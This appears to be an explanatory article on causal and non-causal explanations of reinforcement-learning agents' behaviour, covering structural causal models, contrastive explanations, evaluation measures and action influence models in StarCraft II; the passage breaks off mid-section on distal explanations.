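# Causal and non-causal explanations of agent behaviour

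## What does explaining an agent's behaviour involve, and how is an explanation tested?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, such as a program playing a video game, a robot carrying parcels, or software driving a simulated car. Explaining an agent's behaviour means telling a person why it acted as it did or how it tends to act. Many agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, and what they learn is usually stored in the numbers of a neural network, which people cannot read directly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol was a surprise. David Silver of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly could not explain the move until he had gone through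 the program's calculations. Some methods of explanation are causal and identify what made the difference between the agent's action and an alternative, while others are non-causal and report regularities in what the agent does.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a delivery robot has one parcel and a low battery. It can drop the parcel in a locker beside it, which earns a reward of 4. Or it can charge its battery, drive to the recipient's office and hand over the parcel, which earns 10. The run ends when the robot gives up the parcel.

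The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment (where it is, how much charge it has, whether it still holds the parcel). Charging, driving and dropping the parcel are its *actions*. The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each action, here zero for charging and for driving. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Researchers put these pieces together as a Markov decision process, which Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, μ₀, γ):

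- S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, the locker gives a return of 4 and the office gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so a robot that has learned well goes to the charger, although charging earns no reward.

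Where chance plays a part, the agent has to work with expected returns, and these are called values. V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) the return to expect from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. One equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Most of what there is to explain about the robot's choice lies in the second term, which concerns things that have not happened yet.

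Explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier, a system that labels inputs such as images or loan applications. A classifier handles each case on its own, and an explanation can point to the parts of the input that led to the label. With the robot, pointing to the battery reading is a start, but it leaves out what the charging is for, since the reward arrives two steps later. The robot is also at the charger only because of its previous action, and if somebody has unplugged the charger, the next state will differ from the expected one. Dazeley and colleagues observe that people who share a space with an agent do not automatically know what goal it is pursuing, and that it may switch between sub-goals or weigh several objectives. A robot rewarded only for keeping its battery full would head for the same charger, so that action alone does not reveal the robot's goal.

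Someone who asks "Why did the agent go to the charger just now?" wants a *local* explanation, which covers one decision, while someone who asks "When does the agent break off a delivery to charge?" wants a *global* explanation, which covers the whole policy. A correct local explanation can still give someone the wrong idea of the policy if the decision they asked about was unusual.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

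To explain what made the robot charge, we need a way to write down what depends on what. The standard tool is the structural causal model. Its endogenous variables are the ones under study, and its exogenous variables stand for outside influences that are generally unobservable. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and an exogenous variable. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

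Deng and colleagues use sailors and scurvy. Let F be 1 if a sailor eats fruit, C be 1 if he gets enough vitamin C, and S be 1 if he falls ill with scurvy. Fruit affects scurvy only through vitamin C, so F appears in the equation for C and not in the equation for S. For illustration, suppose the equations run as follows:

- F = U₀, the sailor's eating habits.
- C = 1 if F = 1 or U₁ = 1, where U₁ marks another source of vitamin C.
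- S = 1 if C = 0 and U₂ = 1, where U₂ marks a constitution prone to the disease.

Now suppose that officers eat most of the fruit and also get most of the other fresh food. A survey that compares fruit-eaters with the rest will then overstate the effect of fruit, because most of the men without fruit also lack other fresh food. The survey estimates P(S | F = 0), the rate of scurvy among sailors who happen to eat no fruit. An *intervention* instead replaces the equation for F with F = 0 for every man aboard, including the officers, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The resulting rate is written P(S | do(F = 0)). In this example it is lower than P(S | F = 0), because the officers still have their other food.

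A *counterfactual* concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a sailor who ate no fruit and fell ill would have stayed healthy had he eaten some. His illness implies C = 0 and U₂ = 1, and C = 0 implies U₁ = 0. We hold those outside influences fixed, set F to 1, and run the equations again. C becomes 1 and S becomes 0, so he would have stayed healthy. No experiment could have answered this directly, because the sailor cannot make the same voyage twice. Observation, intervention and counterfactual form a ladder, and Deng and colleagues cite a theorem that being able to answer questions on one rung almost never guarantees being able to answer those on the rungs above.

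A correlation in the robot's log between low battery readings and trips to the charger does not show that the readings caused the trips, since both may come at the end of a shift. Changing the reading while holding everything else fixed would be a better test.

### What people want from an explanation

None of this determines which causes to mention. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, criticised researchers for mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The paper surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find a firmer basis.

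His most influential finding is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*, even when they don't state the alternative. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. What counts as an answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened the door rather than switching on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason for both. Similarly, the robot charged rather than driving straight to the office because its battery would not have lasted. The low battery doesn't explain why it charged rather than using the locker, since the battery was just as low with the locker in reach. It
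 chose to charge over using the locker because the office gives a larger reward, even after discounting. A foil is an alternative *outcome*, whereas the counterfactual in the previous section is a case where the *cause* is absent.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. On Lipton's account, an explanation of why P rather than Q needs only a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, and can leave out everything common to both. But the explainer has to know the foil, Q. A bare "why did it do that?" doesn't specify one, and a system that takes the foil to be "anything else" has to list every cause again. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that there is always a hidden foil. They hold that people sometimes just want to know how something came about, usually out of curiosity.

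People are also selective about which causes they cite. Miller describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which participants read about a Mr. Jones who dies in a car crash. The story's causal chain contains over 20 events, but when participants completed an "if only" sentence, they tended to undo whatever was unusual, which was the scenic route in one version and the early departure in another. For similar reasons, "faulty seals" is a better explanation of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger than "oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary, but oxygen is present at every launch. People also tend to cite deliberate actions rather than accidents or natural events. Statistics satisfy hardly anyone as explanations. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too.

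Finally, Miller treats explanation as conversation. The explainer chooses what to say based on what the other person already believes, and the other person can question it or ask for more. Miller concludes that displaying a causal chain on a screen does not by itself explain anything to a person. This evidence comes largely from people explaining human conduct and everyday events. It is reasonable to expect that people will want the same from a machine, and Miller supports this by noting that they ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, but he does not test it in his review.

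### Four measures and what they miss

Miller also notes that the explainer and the listener may want different things. A designer who wants users to trust a system might do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. This makes explanations hard to test by listeners' approval, because listeners would also approve of a convincing false explanation.

Many researchers do not test their explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. Their keyword search may have missed some, though probably not enough to change this conclusion. Researchers who do test their explanations have not agreed on a standard measure, according to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*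 (2022). Four measures are used repeatedly.

In **task prediction**, the experimenter shows a participant a state s and an explanation, and asks which action the agent will take. Scoring is easy and objective because the policy supplies the right answer, π(s). Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe several drawbacks. The action may be easy to guess. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and someone who can predict each one may still not know what the goal is. The test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, since that would give away the answer. They recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because without one a good score may reflect only common sense. Even a score well above that baseline does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation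 matches what really produced the behaviour. A participant who wrongly believes that the robot charges whenever it is near a charger will still predict correctly if the test cases fit that belief.

The best-known satisfaction scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Participants rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system. The scale defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. People often feel this wrongly, and Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that people sometimes overestimate their grasp of complex systems. The scale's validation was also limited. Thirty-five practitioners judged whether the items were relevant, and then eight volunteers rated "good" and "bad" explanations of things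 like cruise control. The good ones scored much higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. The bad ones were sparse and padded with irrelevant details as well as partly incorrect, so the test cannot show whether the scale would detect an explanation that is fluent, detailed and false.

**Trust scales** ask whether the user finds the system reliable, predictable and safe to depend on. Researchers often give them alongside the satisfaction scale, as in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which paired Hoffman's eight satisfaction items with a questionnaire on trust in automation. More trust is not always better. One statement in the scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend is "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and a user who strongly agrees with this about a fallible agent has been misled. Users should rely on the agent when it is right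 and hold back when it is wrong, but an experimenter can't tell from a total score whether they do without also knowing when the agent was right. Hoffman and colleagues add that trust changes with experience, and advise measuring it repeatedly instead of once at the end.

**Preference rankings.** Participants see several explanations and say which they like best. This is useful because it shows which one people might choose to use. Hoffman and colleagues call willingness to adopt a system perhaps the most powerful test of all, though they concede that many users may settle for shallow explanations. But one explanation will rank highest even if all of them are useless. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, also warns that relying heavily on human judges rewards persuasiveness, because people favour simple explanations. It instead measures properties such as fidelity and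 stability without human participants, which avoids this bias but cannot show whether people understand the explanations.

Users can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people used explanations to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. They gave video clips of similar past situations and one-line descriptions of the agent's next action almost the same ratings for understanding, 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. Yet they identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the clips and 28.7% with the descriptions, where guessing would give 25%. The descriptions were never meant to reveal a goal, so the low score is not a serious criticism of the method. But participants did not notice what they were missing, and when they were "very confident"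 in an answer based on the descriptions, they were right 20.8% of the time.

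## What makes an explanation of behaviour causal?

The clips and descriptions in the Ms. Pac-Man study contained no information about what made the agent move as it did. Someone who gives a causal explanation cites a factor and claims that the agent would have acted differently if that factor had been different. Support for the claim comes from a causal model or from an experiment in which somebody changed the factor. Roughly, causal methods compare two competing hypotheses, whereas non-causal methods describe an agent's behaviour globally or interpret people's queries about it. However, "competing hypotheses" can refer to two quite different comparisons.

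### Fact against foil

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction. The recipient's office is a short way to the right, but the robot turns left and takes the long way round. Someone asks why it turned left rather than right. The hypotheses are two actions, the fact (left) and the foil (right). Nobody doubts that the robot turned left, so the explanation needs to identify what made it turn left rather than right.

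Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write such a question as a pair of statements about the policy π. For a robot in state s, the event to explain is

φ = ⟨[π(s) = left], [π(s) = right]⟩ = ⟨True, False⟩.

They then search a structural causal model for variables whose values caused φ. They take the meaning of "cause" from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose definition exists in several versions. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the simplest, on which X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

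- X = x and φ are both true in the case at hand.
- There is another value x′ of X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would have been false with X set to x′ and W held at its actual values.
- X has no idle parts, meaning that no smaller set of variables taken from X meets the second condition.

When W is empty, the second condition is the "but for" test used in law. Halpern and Pass use an example from the philosopher David Lewis to show why this test is not enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The same reasoning does not make Billy's throw a cause, because we would have to hold fixed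 that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit. The same problem arises for a robot if a closed door makes it turn left and a low-battery rule would have made it turn left a moment later.

The pair φ does not fully capture the foil, because φ becomes false if the robot stops turning left, whatever it does instead. If opening the door on the right would only make the robot wait, the closed door would count as a cause of φ without explaining why the robot turned left rather than right. A strict answer must cite a factor whose change would make the robot turn right.

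### Rival causal models of the same behaviour

Competing hypotheses of the other kind describe different mechanisms for the same behaviour. For example, the robot may have turned left because its sensor showed a closed door, or because it has learned to go left after six in the evening.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, gives a very small example of this. A blue agent and a red agent in a corridor each step left or right at the same moment. One leads, picking its direction at random. The other copies the leader in the same time step, except that 10% of the time it acts at random. The analyst has to find out which agent leads.

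Let B and R be the steps that the blue and red agents take. Déletang and colleagues estimated P(B, R), the probability of each combination of steps, from 1,000 simulated runs. If blue leads, we would naturally write this as P(B) P(R | B), since blue chooses and red responds. If red leads, we would write P(R) P(B | R). But these two products are equal for any pair of variables. The blue-leads and red-leads models therefore give every observation the same probability, so an analyst who starts out undecided about which agent leads will stay undecided, however many runs he watches.

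To break the tie, the experimenters forced the red agent to go left and recorded what the blue agent did.

| What happens | Probability that blue leads |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 |
| Red steps left by itself, blue steps left | 0.500 |
| Red steps left by itself, blue steps right | 0.500 |
| The analyst pushes red left, blue steps left | 0.361 |
| The analyst pushes red left, blue steps right | 0.823 |

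These numbers are easy to reproduce approximately. If blue leads, the push doesn't affect it, and it goes left half the time. If red leads, blue follows it left about 90% of the time, the rate that the published figures imply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue leads is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, if it steps right after the push, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, if it steps left. A single push leaves plenty of doubt, especially when blue goes the same way as red, since a leader would do that half the time by chance. If blue followed red on five pushes in a row, the probability that red leads would rise to about 95%.

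The experiment worked because the analyst had only two hypotheses and one of them was true. If both agents were instead following a hidden signal, blue would ignore a push on red, just as it would if it were leading, and the analyst would have to push blue as well to tell the difference. An intervention can only distinguish between mechanisms that the analyst has thought of. Déletang and colleagues also note that observation alone can sometimes reveal part of a causal structure, although it can't in this case.

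The two comparisons belong to different stages of explaining. Miller separates causal connection, in which people work out the causes of an event, from explanation selection, in which they choose which causes to mention. Comparing rival mechanisms is part of causal connection, and the foil helps with selection. Miller adds that an agent explaining its own decision does not need to guess at the causes, because it is certain of them. That is plausible for a planner that keeps a record of its reasoning, but much less so for a learned policy stored in a neural network, where an analyst may have to experiment on the agent to find the causes.

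An explanation of behaviour need not be causal. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, quote a review of explainable planning that calls explanations *contrastive*, not causal, when they differentiate the properties of two competing hypotheses. One can contrast two actions without knowing anything about causes.

### Four answers about one left turn

Here are four answers that a system might give about the robot at the junction. The figures are invented.

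- **Causal and contrastive.** "It turned left rather than right because its sensor showed the door on the right as closed. With the reading changed to 'open' and everything else the same, it turns right."
- **Contrastive without a causal model.** "From this junction, 92% of past left turns ended in a delivery, against 61% of right turns."
- **A global description.** "The robot takes short routes in the daytime and long ones in the evening, and it breaks off to charge when its battery falls below a fifth."
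- **A reply to a query.** Someone asks, "When does the robot turn left here?" The system searches the robot's log and replies, "When the door on the right is closed."

The causal answer and the reply from the log both explain the behaviour by the door, but they rest on different evidence. Suppose a caretaker closes the door at six every evening. A robot that responds to the clock and a robot that responds to the door will leave identical logs, so the reply from the log will be the same for both. Changing the door reading at noon would distinguish the two robots, for the same reason that pushing the red agent was informative.

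The success rates address the foil directly, and agents can produce such answers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew in which the agent uses its probability of success to answer "why does the agent choose action a and not b?" In the invented case, however, the robot may have turned right mostly at busy times, when deliveries fail whichever way it goes. The rates would then exaggerate the advantage of turning left. They also do not show that the robot's policy depends on anything like them.

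Sorting the answers along three separate lines gives the following.

| Answer | Causal? | Contrastive? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed door reading | Yes | Yes | Local |
| Success rates | No | Yes | Local |
| Description of routes and charging | No | No | Global |
| Reply from the log | No | No | Every left turn at this junction |

Other combinations are possible. An experimenter could close the door in hundreds of different states, find that the robot turns left in nearly all of them, and report a causal explanation of global scope. A full list of the inputs that produced one left turn would be causal and local but have no foil. The question "why does it never turn right in the evening?" is contrastive and concerns the whole policy, and a system could answer it from the log. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combines summaries of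 an agent's strategy with maps that highlight parts of its input, so the local/global distinction also applies to methods without a causal model.

### How researchers sort the methods

Some researchers reserve the word "causal" for methods with a formal causal model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) call their explanations causal because they derive them from a structural causal model, which they use to work out counterfactuals. Their model is an action influence model, in which the agent's actions label the links between variables. The agent learns the strength of these links during training, but the researchers assume their direction in advance. Observation could not establish direction in the corridor, so the causal claims in such a method depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions being right.

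Nashed and colleagues apply a similar standard to other people's work. They compare eight methods in a table that shows which parts of the decision process each one can cite (state factors, rewards, transition probabilities or future values). A column headed "Causal?" has a "Yes" for their own method and the one by Madumal and colleagues, and a "No" for the other six.

| Method | What it can cite | "Causal?" |
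|---|---|---|
| Elizalde and colleagues | State factors | No |
| Russell and Santos | State factors | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Rewards | No |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | Rewards | No |
| Bertram and Peng | Rewards | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Transitions | No |
| Madumal and colleagues | State factors, rewards | Yes |
| Nashed and colleagues | State factors, rewards, transitions, values | Yes |

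The first row is the debatable one. As Nashed and colleagues describe it, the method of Elizalde and colleagues identifies important state factors by how much the value function would change if a factor had a different value. That looks a lot like an intervention, so the "No" does not mean that the method only observes. It gets a "No" because it is a heuristic with no definition of cause behind it, and because a large change in value need not mean a change in action. The robot may expect a much smaller return on a low battery and still turn left. The table also comes from researchers who were presenting a competing method.

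Other surveys rarely classify methods by causality. Saulières groups methods by the kind of information they give the user, so the causal models of Madumal and colleagues appear under "expected outcomes", alongside success probabilities. Deng and colleagues follow the common division between post hoc methods, which explain a finished policy, and intrinsic ones, which make the policy readable from the start. Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer. "Attributive" explanations give reasons for an outcome, "contrastive" ones deal with alternatives, and "actionable" ones show the user what to change. They classify a method that explains reinforcement learning agents with structural causal models as "attributive", though "with a counterfactual flavor".

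A more graded scheme is the ladder of causation, from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. Its three rungs are the observation, intervention and counterfactual of the scurvy example, and Pearl and Mackenzie call them seeing, doing and imagining. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of robots that explain themselves, attach typical questions to each rung:

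- **Seeing**, P(y | x): "How would seeing X change my belief in Y?"
- **Doing**, P(y | do(x), z): "What if I do X?", but also "What am I doing?", "How am I going to do it?" and "Why am I going to do it?"
- **Imagining**, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred: "Why did I do this instead of that?"

Marfil and colleagues place six of the nine approaches they tabulate on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder and three on the top one, a looser standard than that of Nashed and colleagues. One middle-rung approach uses a graph of steps to represent a task shared by a robot and a person. Its designers set the graph's parameters by hand, and the robot uses the graph to explain its progress and the next step. Reading out a plan answers "why am I going to do it?" without anyone having to set a variable and see what follows. Marfil and colleagues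 sort approaches by the question asked and the knowledge needed, whereas Pearl's formulas concern what evidence can establish. The robot's success rates would go on the top rung if only the question mattered, since they answer "why this instead of that?", but the evidence puts them on the bottom rung.

### Simulation without a causal graph

A simulator lets an experimenter rewind a run, change one thing and let the run continue. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues combine such simulations with a language model to explain what several interacting agents do (*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). An experimenter can run these simulations without drawing a causal graph, which raises the question of whether the results count as causal.

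Halpern and Pass argue that causation makes sense wherever counterfactuals do. Roughly, on their account, A caused B if both are true and there is some true fact C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false. A version of the earlier minimality condition also applies. A simulator can supply counterfactuals of this sort, so if Halpern and Pass are right, it can support causal explanations. Déletang and colleagues go further and describe their simulator as a structural causal model. Once they fix the random seed, the program's functions determine each state of the world, observation, memory and action from what came before, so those functions serve as the model's equations even if nobody has drawn its causal graph.

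A graph helps determine which facts to hold fixed. Rerunning a simulation with one factor changed is the but-for test, under which Suzy would not count as having broken the bottle. Allowing any fact to serve as C, the fact held fixed, also gives wrong results. Suppose that the bottle broke on a Tuesday, and let C be "either it is Tuesday or the bottle is whole", which is true. If it had not been Tuesday and C had still been true, the bottle would have been whole, so the day of the week would count as a cause. Halpern and Pass make their definition relative to a language, which determines the statements that can serve as C. If the language contains only statements about the values of variables, joined by "and", their definition reduces to the usual one.

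Halpern and Pass's account also allows backtracking, or reasoning from an action back to its likely cause, which ordinary interventions rule out. If we force the robot to turn right, the door stays closed, because forcing an action does not change what came before it. But someone who backtracks might say, "If it had turned right, the door would have been open." Halpern and Pass note that people use such counterfactuals when they judge causes. A simulation that changes only the action and runs forward will not produce them.

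Simulation is not always possible, because there may be no realistic simulator or its owner may restrict access. Déletang and colleagues therefore tried to answer a counterfactual question from one observed run. An unknown agent enters a room through the only open gate and takes a red pill instead of a green one, and they asked which pill it would have taken had the other gate been open. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, and got a probability of 0.992 that it would again have taken red. The answer depends on that assumption, and they point out that nobody can make meaningful counterfactual claims about the unknown agent without a suitable population of similar agents.

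### Explanation by goals

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that cites a goal, such as "It turned left to get to the charger", is causal. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected people's own explanations of an agent in a strategy game and coded mentions of goals separately from causal relationships. "The point of the game is to kill the enemy" was coded as a goal, and a remark that you need an army to attack was coded as causality. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) also treats causality and purpose as separate pillars, but notes that people most commonly cite an actor's intentions as the *cause* of intentional behaviour.

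Whether a goal gives a causal explanation depends largely on what the goal corresponds to in the agent. In agents with explicit intentions, a goal can be part of an ordinary causal chain. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) defines explanation for such agents. An earlier action explains an outcome if it caused the outcome, or if it caused the intention behind a later action that explains the outcome. For example, a colleague's request for a parcel explains its delivery because the request caused the robot's intention to deliver it.

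A robot trained by reinforcement learning may have no stored intention, but it does have a reward function. Nashed and colleagues include the rewards as variables in one of their causal models, with equations that derive the policy from them. An analyst can then set the reward for delivering the parcel to zero, recompute the policy and see whether the robot still turns left. If it does, the delivery reward did not cause the turn.

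Other methods infer goals from behaviour alone. Montese uses a policy graph, a record of the situations an observer saw the agent in and the moves it made between them. The agent's "intention" to do something is the probability, calculated from this graph, that it will end up doing so. One resulting explanation is that a self-driving car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. Although this explanation is worded causally, the evidence for it is a set of observed frequencies. Montese also points out that the probability mixes how much the agent wants something with how easy it is to get. A robot that rolls down a one-way ramp to the charger would score high on intending to charge, even if it was only trying to reach the lift next to the charger. Montese proposes comparing the score with the highest one the agent could have reached by choosing all of its actions towards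 that goal.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be causal

Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Montese similarly describes explanation as selecting and presenting causal factors. Halpern and Pass think the classic accounts of explanation by Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon have problems because they leave out causality.

Čyras and colleagues are more permissive and accept explanations based on correlation or logic as well as causes. The logical ones are the strongest examples of non-causal explanation. A planner that finds no route to the office can explain this by showing that every route is at least 300 metres long and that the battery lasts for only 200. This proves that no plan could have worked, but it doesn't describe any event that caused the failure. Similarly, a system that reasons from rules can explain a conclusion by listing a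 smallest set of rules and facts from which it follows.

One reply is that even these explanations are useful only because they imply a counterfactual. From the proof about the battery, the user learns that a range of 200 metres rules out every route, so no plan will work until the range increases. Nashed and colleagues argue more generally that explanations often require counterfactual analysis, which requires finding causes. For smallest sets of rules, however, the implied counterfactual can be false. Someone who deletes one rule from the set breaks that derivation but may not change the outcome, because the same conclusion may follow from other rules, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's.

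The reply is right about explanations that people use to change an agent's behaviour or to decide what was at fault, but it goes too far if it is meant to cover every use. A recipient who hears that the robot nearly always takes the long way in the evening can correctly expect her parcel a few minutes later, whether the robot chooses its route based on the door or the time. An engineer who wants it to take the short way needs to know which, because opening the door will not change the route of a robot that relies on the time.

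## How does a causal model of the environment answer "why this and not that"?

Someone watching an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II might ask why it has just built a supply depot rather than barracks. The game log records what followed the depot, but not what would have followed barracks in the same position. Working that out requires a model of how actions affect the game. One example is the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues, and several later methods either build on it or were proposed as alternatives.

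### A graph with actions on its arrows

Madumal and colleagues reduce the game to four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit, and attack. They describe its state with nine variables (listed in full in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith, 2020). Four count the agent's workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and army units (N). Three give the army's health, the army's location and the enemy's location. The last two count destroyed units and buildings.

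An arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. The number of workers affects the number of depots only when the agent builds a depot. Depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains a unit. Each variable has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that influences it, whereas an ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable. The reward variables are those with no outgoing arrows, here destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

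People draw the arrows by hand, and the system learns the equations while the agent is training. It stores every step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these records and fits the equations by regression, which means finding the formula that best predicts the next value. A record in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for depots under that action. If the formulas are linear, the equation for army size when the agent trains a unit looks like this:

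N = β₀ + β₁S + β₂B,

where the regression chooses the three β values. Madumal and colleagues found linear formulas adequate in most of their test environments, though they admit that linearity is a strong assumption for StarCraft II.

The model's causal claims still rest on the hand-drawn arrows. Madumal and colleagues argue that the direction of an effect is much easier to specify by hand than its size, and can be tested against the data. Their argument is reasonable for a game with known rules and nine variables, but it would be harder to defend for city traffic.

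### From the graph to an answer

When a user asks "Why action A?", the system finds the variable that A directly changes and follows the arrows from it to every reward variable it can reach. The whole chain, with its current values, is a complete explanation. In a large graph it would be too long to be useful, so the system gives a *minimally complete explanation*, which has three parts:

- the variable that the action directly changes, which gives the immediate reason for the action;
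- the variables immediately before the rewards in the chain;
- the reward variables themselves.

The rule leaves out anything in between. It keeps the end of the chain because psychologists have found that people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. A reward is only a number, so the variables that lead directly to it help express the goal in terms a person can understand. For the supply depot, the chain runs from depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings. This chain is short enough that the rule omits nothing.

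To answer "Why not action B?", the system first builds the minimally complete explanation for A, the action the agent took, from the current state. It then constructs a counterfactual state for B, keeping the variables that come before B at their current values and using the learned equations to calculate the ones that come after. Finally, it compares the two explanations and keeps only the variables whose values differ, along with the reward variables of A. The result is a *minimally complete contrastive explanation*. Leaving out what the two cases share follows the same principle as Lipton's account of contrastive questions.

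### Why a supply depot and not barracks

In the worked example of Madumal and colleagues, the agent has built a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The system compares these two states:

| | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Army units | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

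Only the number of depots, S, differs, so the explanation consists of S = 1, S = 3 and the two reward variables. A template turns this into a sentence telling the user that building a supply depot is "more desirable", in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is more destroyed units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues describe the counterfactual state as the optimal conditions for choosing barracks, and say the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of S at that moment. On this reading, the 3 means that the agent should build barracks once it has three depots, and it has only one. The formal definition alone does not produce this number. Depots are not on the path from barracks to reward, so running the equations forward from "build barracks" should change the number of barracks but not the number of depots.

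The sentence leaves out most of what the user would want to know. Without the numbers 1 and 3, the user cannot tell that two more depots would change the answer. It also leaves out barracks, which the question was about. Army size is missing because it is 22 in both states, but without it the user cannot see how depots are linked to destroyed buildings. A depot allows the agent to support a larger army, which the agent must still train and send to attack. A better sentence from the same model would be: "I have one depot, and depots limit the size of my army. With three, I would build barracks." Madumal and colleagues showed the relevant part of the graph next to the text in their experiment, which would have helped people fill in the missing steps.

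### Explaining the game or explaining the agent

Even the better sentence makes a claim about the agent, "I would build barracks", but the model contains only the effects of actions on the game, not the agent's policy. If an agent chose its actions by rolling a die and happened to build a depot in this position, the system would produce the same explanation from the same graph, equations and optimal values, including the claim that a depot was more desirable. The same four researchers acknowledge this in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writing that the equations model "the environment rather than the policy". The explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it.

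Madumal and colleagues originally defended their model partly by its purpose, which was to explain behaviour through knowledge of how actions influence the environment. They argue that equations can be "approximate but still useful for explanation". They also tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action. Since the model has no policy, they had to assume that the agent tries to act optimally and will take the action with the largest predicted effect. This worked well in StarCraft II but poorly for a simulated walking robot. People who saw the explanations also predicted the StarCraft agent's behaviour better than people who saw none.

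The defence is fairly convincing for a competent agent. Training rewards actions that have good effects, so an action's effects are often part of the reason the agent learned to take it. The defence is much weaker when the agent makes a mistake, which is when people are most likely to want an explanation. Suppose the agent has built far more depots than it can use, and someone asks why it built another. The graph still links depots to destroyed buildings, so the explanation presents the mistake as part of a plan.

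### Adding the policy and the next action

The distal explanation model is partly an attempt to fix this. It uses a decision tree trained on stored pairs of states and actions to imitate the agent. The tree picks an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. It has at most as many endpoints as there are actions, so that people can read it. To explain an action, the system lists the variables that the tree checked to reach it.

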